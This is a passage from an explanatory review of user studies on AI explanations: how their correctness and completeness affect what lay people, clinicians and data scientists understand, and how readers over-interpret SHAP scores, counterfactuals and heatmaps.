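The researchers then built a model that did the opposite. It consisted of readable rules, so they could show it directly to some of the students. They also produced three high-fidelity explanations of it. Each of 41 students saw either the model or one explanation, and answered whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

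| What the students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation 1 | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation 2 | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation 3 | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten people, so one answer could change a percentage by about ten points, but chance is very unlikely to produce a gap between 9.1 and 88 per cent. The students' reasons show that they mostly looked for race and gender. That was sensible, but they wrongly assumed that a feature missing from the explanation was also missing from the model.

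The researchers had told all the students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. With no unwarned group for comparison, the study cannot show whether the warning reduced trust, but it did not prevent the mistake. Six other students could explore the model with an interactive tool, for example by asking how it treats defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model, though six people are too few for a reliable figure.

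A company can also choose explanations that flatter its model. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) notes that providers can select explanations that are hard to contest.

### Silence, importance and advice

Readers also reach false conclusions when nobody is trying to hide anything, because they fill in what an explanation leaves out.

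*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 350 people judged whether loan applicants would repay on time, with advice from a model biased against women. One version used gender, while another used the applicant's university and marked down graduates of women's colleges. Some participants also saw a chart of how much each feature counted, calculated from the model's own weights.

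When the chart included gender, it helped people notice that the model was unfair, but when it included university instead, it made no significant difference to how fair they thought the model was. Some found a justification for the bias, such as that an applicant "didn't go to a good college". Both versions were accurate, but they made decisions less fair, because people who saw either chart accepted fewer women than people who saw none.

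Readers also mistake a feature's importance for advice. US lenders must tell refused applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, explain that a notice may list no more than four. The official guidance suggests finding these reasons by comparing the applicant with the average of other people, rather than with the point at which the decision would change.

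Shanklin and colleagues show how a notice that lists only real reasons can still mislead an applicant about what to correct. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 points to her risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit applications add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 points evenly, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice limited to two reasons lists the late payments and the recent applications. Yet correcting either of the other two factors would lower her score by 4 points, more than correcting either listed factor. If her file overstates her credit use, the notice gives her no reason to check that figure.

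Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this notice, but it would not fix every notice. For example, a penalty may apply when either of two factors is bad. If both are bad, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking would omit both.

Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, found the same problem with a model trained on real credit data. For one applicant the model rejected, the four features with the highest SHAP scores were all useless as advice. The applicant could not change some of them, such as age, and no change to the others, such as credit use, would have led to approval. Changing either monthly income or the number of credit lines, neither of which was among the four, could have led to approval.

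Cheon and colleagues propose scoring each feature by the share of possible changes to it that would lead to approval. In their example, a model refuses a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor. It would approve the same person with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores two-thirds. Adding a guarantor leads to approval, so that feature scores 1. Age scores 0 because nobody can choose to change it. If every feature scores 0, the applicant must change several at once or cannot get approval at all.

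An accurate explanation can also mislead people about the world, not just about the model. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems’ predictions skew lay users’ causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) found that people who read counterfactual explanations were more likely to see the features in them as real causes. An applicant who reads that one fewer loan would have changed the decision may conclude that her loans make her more likely to default, although the network may have learned only that loans and defaults tend to occur together.

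### Understanding what is there and missing what is not

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues studied how often people read too much into an explanation. They asked 200 people in the United Kingdom, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The models predicted whether someone had a high risk of a chronic disease and were simple enough to read directly, so every explanation was perfectly faithful and any misunderstanding had to come from the reader.

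Each participant saw four kinds of explanation and judged two statements about each. The explanation showed whether one statement was true, but did not contain enough information to judge the other, so the right answer was "cannot infer". These are the results for the statements that people could judge:

- a map of how the prediction changes with two features: 85 per cent correct
- a chart of how important each feature is overall: 68 per cent
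- a counterfactual: 53 per cent
- the model itself, as an equation or a decision tree: 50 per cent

For the other statements, people did best with counterfactuals, answering 39 per cent correctly, and significantly worse with the other three kinds. Guessing among the three answers would give about 33 per cent. People chose "cannot infer" fewer than two times in eight on average, although it was correct four times. Those who understood more of what the explanations showed were not significantly better at recognizing what was missing. With the importance charts and the models themselves, people who over-interpreted were more confident than people who gave the right answer.

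Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easy to understand are more misleading, but the evidence is mixed. Counterfactuals were harder to understand than the map and the chart, and misled people less. But the model itself was the hardest to understand, and people did not over-interpret it significantly less than the map or the chart. The statements also differed between kinds of explanation, so some may have been harder than others.

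### Why more explanations did not help

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people without training in machine learning to find out how such mistakes arise. A neural network had scored Alex, an applicant for a higher credit card limit. The participants saw SHAP scores, a counterfactual and a set of response curves, each showing how Alex's score would change if one feature changed. They used one explanation at a time to answer four questions, although no single explanation had enough information to answer all of them. The questions were which features mattered most, whether a given feature had helped or hurt Alex, what would happen if that feature increased, and what Alex could do to get a score of 50.

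The participants seldom said that the information was missing and instead invented rules for inferring it from what they had. All nine judged how important a feature was from the slope or shape of its curve, and seven assumed that the features in the counterfactual were the most important ones. Four took a negative SHAP score to show which way to change the feature. One reasoned about three features that "their values were low and we need to increase them". All nine also expected Alex's curves to hold for other applicants.

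The researchers then showed participants all three explanations together, which provided the answers to all four questions. Most participants stuck with the explanation they liked best. They treated another explanation as confirmation if it seemed to agree with their reading and ignored it if it didn't. One participant could not make sense of the SHAP scores, dismissed them, and kept reading importance from the curves.

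A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation did not reliably help either. It gave people the right information but never told them why their first explanation could not provide it, so those who thought they already had the answer had no reason to change it. One participant read the SHAP scores and still believed that the features in the counterfactual were the important ones.

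### Stating what an explanation cannot show

Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chatbot that corrects this misreading. If someone looking at the curves asks which feature matters most, the chatbot explains that the curves show how the score responds to changes in a feature, not how much each feature contributed to the current score. It then shows an explanation that answers the question.

The second step follows an earlier proposal. In *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) argue that listing everything an explanation leaves out would overwhelm the reader. They suggest adding a complementary explanation that fills the gaps where readers are most likely to make their own assumptions. For example, if cholesterol contributes most to a predicted risk of heart attack, a patient may think that lowering it is enough. A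 counterfactual can show that lower blood pressure and more exercise would together change the prediction. The two explanations need some common ground, such as the same patient and features, or the reader will struggle to connect them.

The trial of the chatbot had 316 participants. Each saw either SHAP scores or response curves for two applicants. One group got only the explanation. A second group used a chatbot that stated why the explanation could not answer a question, and a third used the full version, which also showed a complementary explanation. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. For six of the questions, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". This is how often people recognized that:

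| Explanation | No chatbot | Limits stated | Limits stated, complementary explanation added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP scores | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Response curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

With SHAP scores, accuracy on the questions that the explanation did answer also rose, from 67.6 per cent without the chatbot to 80.4 per cent with the full version, so the participants had not just become more willing to answer "cannot tell".

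Part of the improvement may come from practice, because people with a chatbot had to ask at least ten questions and spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 minutes for the others. Comparing the two chatbots is fairer because their users spent almost the same time. In that comparison, the complementary explanation added 16 points for SHAP scores and 26 for the curves. No group received a complementary explanation without the statement of limits, so the evidence that people need both comes partly from the nine interviews. Even people who received both missed more than a third of the unsupported conclusions, although they were tested within minutes of a conversation designed to prevent such mistakes.

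### Safe at 95 per cent?

If a bank uses an explanation that is not fully correct, it can reduce the risk of misleading people by stating how inaccurate the explanation is and what it covers, and by checking that the errors are not concentrated in the decisions that matter. Each measure prevents only some false conclusions.

Stating an explanation's error rate helps people who use it to predict decisions. A loan officer who knows that the surrogate tree mispredicts one application in twenty can allow for that. But someone who reads the postcode rule and learns that it matches 95 per cent of decisions would still conclude that the lender ignores race. In the bail study, two explanations with fidelities above 97 per cent misled most of the students who saw them.

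An average can also hide errors where they matter most, as it did for Burger's surrogates. Suppose the tree matches 96 per cent of 10,000 decisions, and 300 of its 400 errors fall among the 1,000 applicants closest to the bank's limit. For an officer who reviews only those borderline cases, the tree is wrong 30 per cent of the time.

Such a check has to compare the right groups. In the town with mixed postcodes, the rule is wrong for 5 per cent of black applicants, 5 per cent of white applicants and 5 per cent of applicants in each postcode. Only a breakdown by race and postcode together shows that it is wrong for every black applicant from North. In the town where race and postcode match perfectly, the rule makes no errors, so an auditor would have to submit applications that differ only in race to test whether race affects the decision.

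Of the three measures, only a statement of scope addresses this case. The lender could add that the rule reproduces the network's decisions but does not show which inputs the network uses. However, the law students received a similar warning, and most of those who saw an explanation that didn't mention race or gender still trusted the model. Goyal and colleagues got better results with a more specific statement, telling participants that the model favoured men and showing them which colleges were mainly for women. Participants who also had the charts recognized the unfairness more often and accepted more women. Even so, their decisions were not significantly fairer than those of people who received neither charts nor statements.

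The safest addition is therefore a direct answer to the question that the reader would otherwise answer wrongly. For the postcode rule, the addition would state that the network uses race. For the applicant whose letter contains three true statements, the letter would only need to add that her age also raised her score and that paying off her other loans would not be enough for approval. If no change would be enough for approval, Cheon and colleagues suggest withholding the list of reasons and notifying the developers or a regulator.

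The bank has to find out which wrong conclusions readers draw from its letters. Xuan and colleagues recommend that tests of explanations include questions the explanation cannot answer. Before sending the letters, the bank could show a sample to a hundred people like its applicants and ask whether age affected the decision and whether paying off the loans would lead to approval.

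## What people learn at different levels of correctness and completeness

If the bank tested its letters on a hundred people, it would find out whether the letters mislead, but not whether readers would learn more from letters that were more correct or more complete. To find that out, researchers have to explain the same component to different groups at different levels of correctness and completeness and test what each group has learned, which few have done.

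### Four ways to explain a song

Kulesza and colleagues built a program that recommended songs to 17 people, none of whom had a background in computer science. Each participant first named five artists. Among 200,000 users of the music site Last.fm, the program found the 15 whose taste was most similar to the participant's, and picked 20 artists those users often listened to. Then 100 decision trees voted on songs by those artists, using features such as tempo and loudness. Participants listened to up to eight songs, with explanations on paper, and said after each one why they thought the program had chosen it.

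Correctness varied only in the explanation of how the program chose songs. The most correct version described the vote of the 100 decision trees and showed a sample of them. The medium version showed a single tree trained to imitate the 100, and the least correct showed a tree that used only one feature.

Everyone got a full list of the features the program could use, and the explanations varied in completeness by what else they showed. The least complete version showed five of the 15 similar listeners. The medium version showed ten, along with the program's confidence in each song. The most complete version showed all 15, the confidence, and a flow chart of the whole process.

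The researchers scored each person's understanding by subtracting the number of false statements they made about the program from the number of true ones and converting the result to a scale from 0 to 10. The best score was 8.4.

| Correctness | Completeness | People | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (100 trees) | High | 4 | Three of the four best scores |
| Low (one feature) | High | 4 | Second-best average |
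| Medium (one tree) | Medium | 5 | Mostly among the lowest scores |
| High (100 trees) | Low | 4 | Among the lowest scores |

This surprised the researchers, who had expected the fullest explanations to overwhelm people and the medium ones to work best.

The study measured trust by asking people how accurate and how complete the explanations seemed. The three lowest ratings came from people who saw the one-feature tree, one of whom could not understand why the explanation kept returning to loudness. This group correctly judged the explanations inaccurate, but also judged them incomplete, despite having seen the most complete version. Most people whose explanations were both the most complete and the most correct trusted them highly. Across all the groups, the ratings for accuracy and completeness differed by only 1.5 points on a 21-point scale, so we can't tell from a user's distrust whether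 an explanation is inaccurate or incomplete.

### Why completeness came first

Kulesza and colleagues concluded that completeness matters more than correctness, because the two groups with the most complete explanations understood the program best. On average, people in those groups named more features that the program used (5.5 compared with 4.3) and fewer that it didn't (4.6 compared with 6.3). They also thought the explanations were more worth the effort. People with the most correct explanations expressed more than twice as much uncertainty as the others. The researchers recommend explaining a system both correctly and completely. If users find that too much work, the researchers recommend simplifying the explanation before leaving parts of it out.

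The study's design does not support this ranking well. The only group given explanations with low correctness was given ones with high completeness, so either property could account for its results. That group was the best at describing how the program chose artists, but the explanation of that step was correct in every version. The explanation of how the program chose songs did vary in correctness, and only people given explanations high in both correctness and completeness could describe that step. The study therefore gives little reason to think that people can learn how a component works from an incorrect explanation of it.

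The researchers also suspect that the complicated sheets about the 100 trees drew attention away from the flow chart. Their evidence is that the high-correctness groups looked at the chart about half as often as the low-correctness group, but one of the high-correctness groups never received it.

Seventeen people are too few to settle any of this. Most groups had only four people, so one unusual person makes up a quarter of the group. The researchers call the study qualitative and report no significance tests. Even if the explanations had made no difference, there was about a 12 per cent chance that at least one of the four groups would take three or more of the four best scores. The study is a good source of hypotheses, but a bank could not base a target on it.

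### Predicting an AI from its heatmaps

Baer and colleagues varied only the correctness of explanations in a study with 200 participants. They tested understanding with forward simulation, in which people use an explanation to predict a component's output.

Each participant saw irregular curves that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. The researchers had simulated both the curves and the classes, without a real AI. Curves in class A had an added peak and those in class B an added valley, in a stretch covering 15 per cent of the curve. The rest of the curve had peaks and valleys of similar size, so people needed the heatmap to find the stretch that determined the class.

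To make the heatmaps less correct, the researchers moved the highlighted area sideways. At 85 per cent correctness, for example, 15 per cent of the highlight covered a neighbouring stretch that was irrelevant to the class. Each participant saw heatmaps of only one level. Participants practised on 20 curves, learning the AI's answer after each prediction, and then predicted 20 more without feedback. Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy.

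| Correctness of the heatmaps | Average accuracy | People who named the true rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

The averages combine people who learned to predict the AI with people who did not. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 curves correctly, while many others did little better than chance. At 70 and 55 per cent correctness, nobody predicted more than 15. Lower correctness therefore reduced the number of people who learned, rather than making everyone slightly worse at predicting.

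Most people could not state the rule even when the heatmap was fully correct. Of the 23 who predicted well, 12 named the rule, nine described something else and two reported no pattern. Some may have understood the rule without being able to put it into words. But the heatmap also showed only where the decisive stretch was, so people had to work out for themselves what the AI detected there. In the terms used for the loan network, the explanation correctly identified the features but left out the computation.

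People were poor judges of how much they had learned. With fully correct heatmaps, 59 per cent agreed that they understood how the AI worked. When the heatmaps were 55 per cent correct, 37 per cent still agreed, although accuracy was barely above chance.

### Why 85 per cent is not a safe target

Accuracy was 6.6 percentage points lower with explanations that were 85 per cent correct than with fully correct ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. That interval includes a loss of 10 points, or two more errors in 20 predictions, which Baer and colleagues had decided in advance would matter. They call the comparison inconclusive, so a bank could not use it to justify accepting explanations that are 85 per cent correct.

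Fully correct heatmaps raised accuracy 19 points above chance, and 85 per cent correct heatmaps raised it 12.5 points, so the estimated advantage over guessing shrank by about a third. Accuracy fell another 8.1 points between 85 and 70 per cent correctness. This drop was only slightly larger than the first, but it was the only one that was statistically significant. The results suggest a threshold somewhere between 70 and 100 per cent, below which further errors make little difference because people are already close to guessing.

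The heatmaps in the 85 per cent group all had the same kind of error. Each was slightly misplaced but still highlighted most of the decisive stretch. A method could reach the same average with heatmaps that were perfect for 85 curves in 100 and entirely misplaced for the other 15. Users might learn the rule from the perfect heatmaps, or the others might badly mislead them.

### Wrong explanations of right answers

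Other experiments compare correct explanations with plainly wrong ones and measure how well people do a task with an AI's help. In these studies, an explanation counts as correct if it fits the answer the AI gave, whether or not it describes how the AI reached that answer.

Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 136 people to identify birds in 12 photographs, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right about half of them. Some people also read a description of the bird's features, and others saw the three photographs ranked as most similar in the AI's data. A description counted as correct if it fitted the species the AI had named, and the photographs counted as correct if they all showed that species.

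Wrong explanations led people who knew little about birds to identify fewer of them. With photographs, they identified 49.3 per cent of the birds when the explanation was correct and 36.7 per cent when it was wrong. With descriptions, the figures were 48.8 and 42.9 per cent.

Correct photographs could mislead people who knew birds well. When these people had first given the right answer and the AI then gave a wrong one, they kept their own answer 57 per cent of the time if the photographs did not match the AI's answer, but only 29 per cent of the time if they did. The AI's mistake was more convincing when all three photographs showed the wrong species it had named, and easier to notice when they showed assorted species.

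In *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025), four groups of 40 people sorted pictures of buildings into three architectural styles, and then sorted more pictures without help. The language model GPT-4o wrote the explanations. The AI's answer was always right, but some explanations were wrong because they described features of another style.

| Help from the AI | Accuracy with help | Accuracy alone afterwards |
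|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| Answer only | 87.9% | 65.4% |
| Answer and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% |

While people had help, those with wrong explanations did significantly worse than those with correct ones. Once the help ended, the gap was 9.2 points but not statistically significant (p = 0.085), though the paper's abstract presents impaired ability to do the task alone as a finding. A final questionnaire, in which people described the three styles, gives better evidence of lasting harm. People who had read wrong explanations scored 54.6 per cent, significantly less than the 62.4 per cent scored by people who had seen only the AI's answers. People who had read correct explanations scored no higher than those who had seen only the answers.

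### When better scores do not help people

Developers usually choose the explanation method with the highest correctness score, assuming that people will learn more from it. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested this assumption with 1,150 people and six methods that produce heatmaps of pictures. Participants studied pictures with a model's classifications and, in most groups, heatmaps. They then predicted, without heatmaps, how the model would classify new pictures, so they had to rely on what they had learned about the model and could not read the answer off the explanation.

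How much the heatmaps helped people predict a model's answers depended on the task. One model told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. By the last of three sessions, people without heatmaps predicted its answers correctly 62.9 per cent of the time, while people who had studied heatmaps from the best method did so 84.1 per cent of the time. On a task with leaves, every method helped to some extent. On a set of everyday photographs, half of which the model had misclassified, no method helped overall.

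None of the correctness scores, which were calculated by removing the highlighted pixels, predicted when a method would help. The complexity of the heatmaps, and how hard it was to tell which feature they highlighted, better indicated when they would fail. For example, a highlighted patch of snow is easy to interpret, but a highlighted patch of an animal's head could refer to its shape, colour or texture.

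Baer and colleagues describe a similar result by Nguyen and colleagues, who found no relationship between correctness scores and how well people and an AI classified images together. Participants often succeeded despite poor heatmaps, probably because they could recognize what was in the pictures without using the heatmaps.

These studies do not show that correctness is irrelevant to understanding. The methods they compared also produce different-looking heatmaps, and the methods' correctness scores were often close. The scores may also be unreliable, since different measures of correctness agree only moderately. When Baer and colleagues set correctness directly and kept the appearance of the heatmaps constant, large differences in correctness did affect what people learned.

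### How much detail, and when to show it

If more complete explanations help, a designer has to decide how much people will read. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) summarizes a 2018 study of 100 people by Narayanan and colleagues, in which longer explanations made participants slower and less satisfied.

One common remedy is progressive disclosure: showing users a short explanation first and the rest if they ask for it. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, cites earlier work in which people benefited from getting simple feedback first and detail later.

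In *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2026) tested both how much detail to give and how to reveal it. Their explanations described an AI system's training data, including how it was collected. The 32 participants said they trusted and understood the system more after detailed explanations than after summaries, and they preferred the detail although it took more mental effort. Revealing the detail in steps made people feel they had learned more but did not reliably reduce the effort.

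People can feel they understand a system without understanding it. The researchers tried to test actual understanding by asking participants for the system's strengths and weaknesses. Their later paper, *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (Anik and Bunt, 2026), calls the accuracy of these critiques a limited measure because participants could draw different, defensible conclusions from the same information. Some participants also read only parts of the detailed version. Anik and Bunt warn that detail may therefore make people overestimate how well they understand a system.

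People's impressions of an explanation can differ from what they learn from it. In the chatbot trial by Xuan and colleagues, stating the limits of SHAP scores helped people recognize those limits, but they rated the explanation as less detailed than people who weren't told the limits did. Adding a complementary explanation removed this disadvantage. If a bank chose between letters by asking customers which seemed more complete, it might reject the one that states its limits.

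### Which matters more?

The experiments seem to disagree partly because they gave "correct" different meanings and set people different tasks.

| Study | What made an explanation correct | What people had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Kulesza and colleagues | It described the program's own trees, not a simpler model | Describe how the program worked |
| Baer and colleagues | The heatmap covered the decisive stretch | Predict the AI with the heatmap |
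| Colin and colleagues | Removing the highlighted pixels changed the output | Predict the model without the heatmap |
| Morrison and colleagues | It fitted the species the AI named | Identify birds with the AI's help |
| Spitzer and colleagues | It fitted the style the AI named | Classify buildings with help, then alone |

The last two studies provide little evidence about whether people understood the AI. If a model recognized a bird by the branch it sat on, the bird study would count an accurate explanation of this as wrong.

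The other three are compatible. Large errors about which features matter prevent most people from learning to predict a component. Removing those errors is not enough, because a heatmap can be fully correct and still omit what the component does with the features. This omission may be why so few people named the rule about peaks and valleys, and why heatmaps helped with snow but not with everyday photographs. People may also have done well with the flow chart because it described a process rather than a list of features. On this reading, correctness and completeness are both necessary, and the evidence does not show which a designer should give up first.

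To settle that, an experiment would have to vary correctness and completeness independently. Researchers could simulate a loan network that follows a known rule and write explanations at three levels of correctness, such as 100, 90 and 80 per cent. Each level would have three versions, which name one cause, several causes, or all the causes and how they combine. Nine groups would each get one of these explanations, and a tenth would get none, to show whether poor explanations are useless or harmful. Because more complete explanations tend to be longer, researchers would add true but irrelevant text to the shorter ones to make the lengths equal. Afterwards, without the explanations, participants would predict new decisions, state the rule and advise a refused applicant.

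Such a study would need about 1,250 people in ten groups, slightly more than Colin and colleagues recruited. Each group needs about 125 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 6.6-point drop in accuracy from a modest loss of correctness, if scores vary as much as they did among the people who predicted curves. If people learned more from a complete explanation at 90 per cent correctness than from a fully correct one that named a single cause, that would support the ranking Kulesza and colleagues proposed, at least for rules of that kind.

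## What explanations do for doctors, engineers and auditors

Most of these experiments gave volunteers a task outside their own work. The bank's explanations will often go to professionals, whose expertise might remove some of the limits. But an explanation of a learned component requires two kinds of expertise, and few people have both. A domain expert knows the field where the component is used, as a doctor knows medicine or a loan officer knows lending. A model expert, such as the bank's engineer, knows how learned components and explanation methods work.

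Suppose a chart shows the network's risk score jumping at exactly three open loans. The engineer can confirm the jump by running the network on altered applications, but she may see nothing wrong with it. The loan officer remembers that an old application form recorded any number above three as three, so he suspects that the jump comes from the form, but he cannot tell whether the chart describes the network correctly.

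This gap may be widening. *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts* (Simkute, 2024) reviewed research on professionals who use AI and found that newer experts tend to know more about AI and less about their field than older ones. Domain experts often reject explanations as too technical or irrelevant to their task.

### Doctors and a model that looked at bones

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published one of the largest tests of whether doctors can use explanations to catch a faulty model. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the trial. In it, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read about real patients with respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. For most patients, they also saw a model's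 ratings.

The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models. One rated pneumonia as very likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Half the participants saw only the ratings, and the other half also saw heatmaps showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used most.

Without a model, participants were right about 73 per cent of the time. Ratings from a sound model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with heatmaps. Ratings from a biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points with heatmaps. The 2.3-point recovery with heatmaps was not statistically significant. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the heatmaps may have undone more than half of the harm or none of it.

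These heatmaps did reveal the bias. For one patient without pneumonia, the heatmap highlighted bones outside the lungs, because bone density indicates a patient's age. Some participants still diagnosed pneumonia. To catch the error, a doctor had to trust that the heatmap accurately described the model, notice that the highlighted area was irrelevant to pneumonia, and conclude that they should disregard the rating. The heatmap correctly showed which part of the image affected the rating, but not why that part mattered. The statement "This model is responding to the patient's age" would have been easier to act on.

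### Most of the gain comes from the prediction

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of a model's prediction from the effect of its explanation. Nine sonographers and a junior obstetrician estimated the age of fetuses from 65 ultrasound images, first unaided, then with a model's estimate, and finally with an explanation as well. The explanation compared parts of the image with similar parts of images from the model's training data.

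*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) describes a study with the same three steps. In this study, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, and the explanations were heatmaps. The table compares both studies with Jabbour's.

| Participants | Measure | No AI | AI's output | Output and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital clinicians, sound model | Correct diagnoses | 73.0% | 75.9% | 77.4% |
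| Hospital clinicians, biased model | Correct diagnoses | 73.0% | 61.7% | 63.9% |
| Neurosurgeons | Correct diagnoses | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Ultrasound clinicians | Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |

In each row, the explanation changed the result much less than the output did. The explanation's effect was not statistically significant for the neurosurgeons or the ultrasound clinicians. Because the ultrasound clinicians always saw the explanations last, practice may account for part of their small improvement.

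Individual results varied widely around the averages. One ultrasound clinician agreed with the model on 49 per cent of images before seeing explanations and 98 per cent afterwards, while another went from 97 to 69 per cent. Some clinicians made larger errors with explanations than without. Those who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, but neither experience nor earlier opinions of AI predicted who would benefit.

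Anything that persuaded clinicians to copy the model would have improved their estimates, whether or not they understood it, because the model's own average error was only 9.4 days. Nicolson and colleagues therefore also measured how often clinicians relied on the model when it was closer to the truth than they were, and ignored it when it was further away. Clinicians did this 65.8 per cent of the time with predictions alone and 69.2 per cent with explanations, again not a significant difference.

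### What reviews of medical studies count

Ud Din and colleagues gathered 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly, and 20 of 22 studies found them useful for clinical work. Of the 34 studies that measured decisions, Ud Din and colleagues counted 23 as positive.

That last figure overstates what explanations contribute. The review's positive results include the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5 to 88.5 per cent, most of which came from the AI's prediction. The studies are also small, with a median of ten clinicians, and the review rates about 60 per cent of them at high risk of bias. The results are less favourable in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of medical decision aids that compares AI with and without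 explanations. Explanations improved performance in five of 13 studies, had no effect in six and made it worse in two.

Only six of the 51 imaging studies directly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong advice. Two found that they did, and both used designs meant to counter over-reliance, such as giving doctors contrasting explanations. Two others found harm. In one, clinicians followed the AI in 86 per cent of the deliberately misclassified cases. In the other, more detailed explanations made the 28 clinicians less accurate at assessing possible breast cancers.

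Explanations can help doctors tell good AI advice from bad in some settings. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* cites a study in which clinicians with explanations were better at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. But a benefit seen in the laboratory may not carry over to a hospital. In the only live trial among the more reliable imaging studies, 45 emergency doctors received predictions and heatmaps during their normal work. The model was highly accurate, but the doctors did not change their diagnoses.

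### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

Written reasons might suit doctors better than heatmaps, because doctors explain their own diagnoses in words. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested this with 101 radiologists in the United States. Each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group worked without AI, and the others got one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, a language model that is now several generations old:

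- a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, which raised accuracy by 5.0 points
- a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, which raised it by 2.5 points
- a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, which raised it by 12.2 points

Only the last gain was statistically significant. The step-by-step group also did significantly better than the group that saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, by 7.2 points.

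Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognize the model's mistakes, but it did so only in comparison with the list. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it 30 per cent of the time if they saw its reasoning and 25 to 31 per cent of the time if they saw only the diagnosis. Those who saw the list accepted a wrong first suggestion at least 63 per cent of the time.

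Part of the gain came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75 per cent when it did not. When the researchers kept only the cases in which its diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning brought no significant benefit. As they note, this also removes cases where help could matter most. Results were still better with the reasoning in a different analysis that adjusted statistically for GPT-4's correctness.

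The radiologists seem to have relied little on whether the reasoning was medically sound. They followed correct diagnoses 94 per cent of the time when the reasoning contained errors and 91 per cent of the time when it did not. The trial did not test whether the reasoning described how GPT-4 had reached its diagnosis, and the radiologists could not have known whether it did.

### Experience protects only partly

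A domain expert who sees that a model's answer is wrong can overrule it without understanding the model. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured how well experts do this. The researchers showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

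Wrong suggestions reduced inexperienced radiologists' accuracy in rating mammograms from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent, and that of very experienced radiologists from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. The radiologists received no explanations, so the experiment shows how large a loss of accuracy explanations would have to prevent.

An explanation designed to suit domain experts could make this harder. Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) argue in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* that practitioners gain little from a list of scores such as "age +0.12, blood pressure −0.08". They say that someone choosing a dose of medicine needs to know why a recommendation makes clinical sense, given the patient and established care, and that a language model could explain this. They based their proposal partly on interviews with six nurses and six AI experts.

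Such an explanation would be more useful to a doctor who wants to learn or to check the recommendation against medical knowledge. But a language model could write a sensible medical case for a rating that was actually based on the patient's bone density, and the better the case, the less likely the doctor would be to notice. Meske and colleagues present their approach as a complement to explanations of the model, and acknowledge that keeping such explanations faithful is an open problem.

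### Data scientists and planted faults

Model experts should be better at noticing when a model has learned something it should not have. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted from US census data whether someone earned over $50,000, along with a tutorial and one of two explanation tools. One tool showed SHAP scores for a model made of many decision trees, and the other showed the curves of an additive model, which people can read directly.

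The researchers had built four faults into the data and asked questions that should have led people to them. They gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion.

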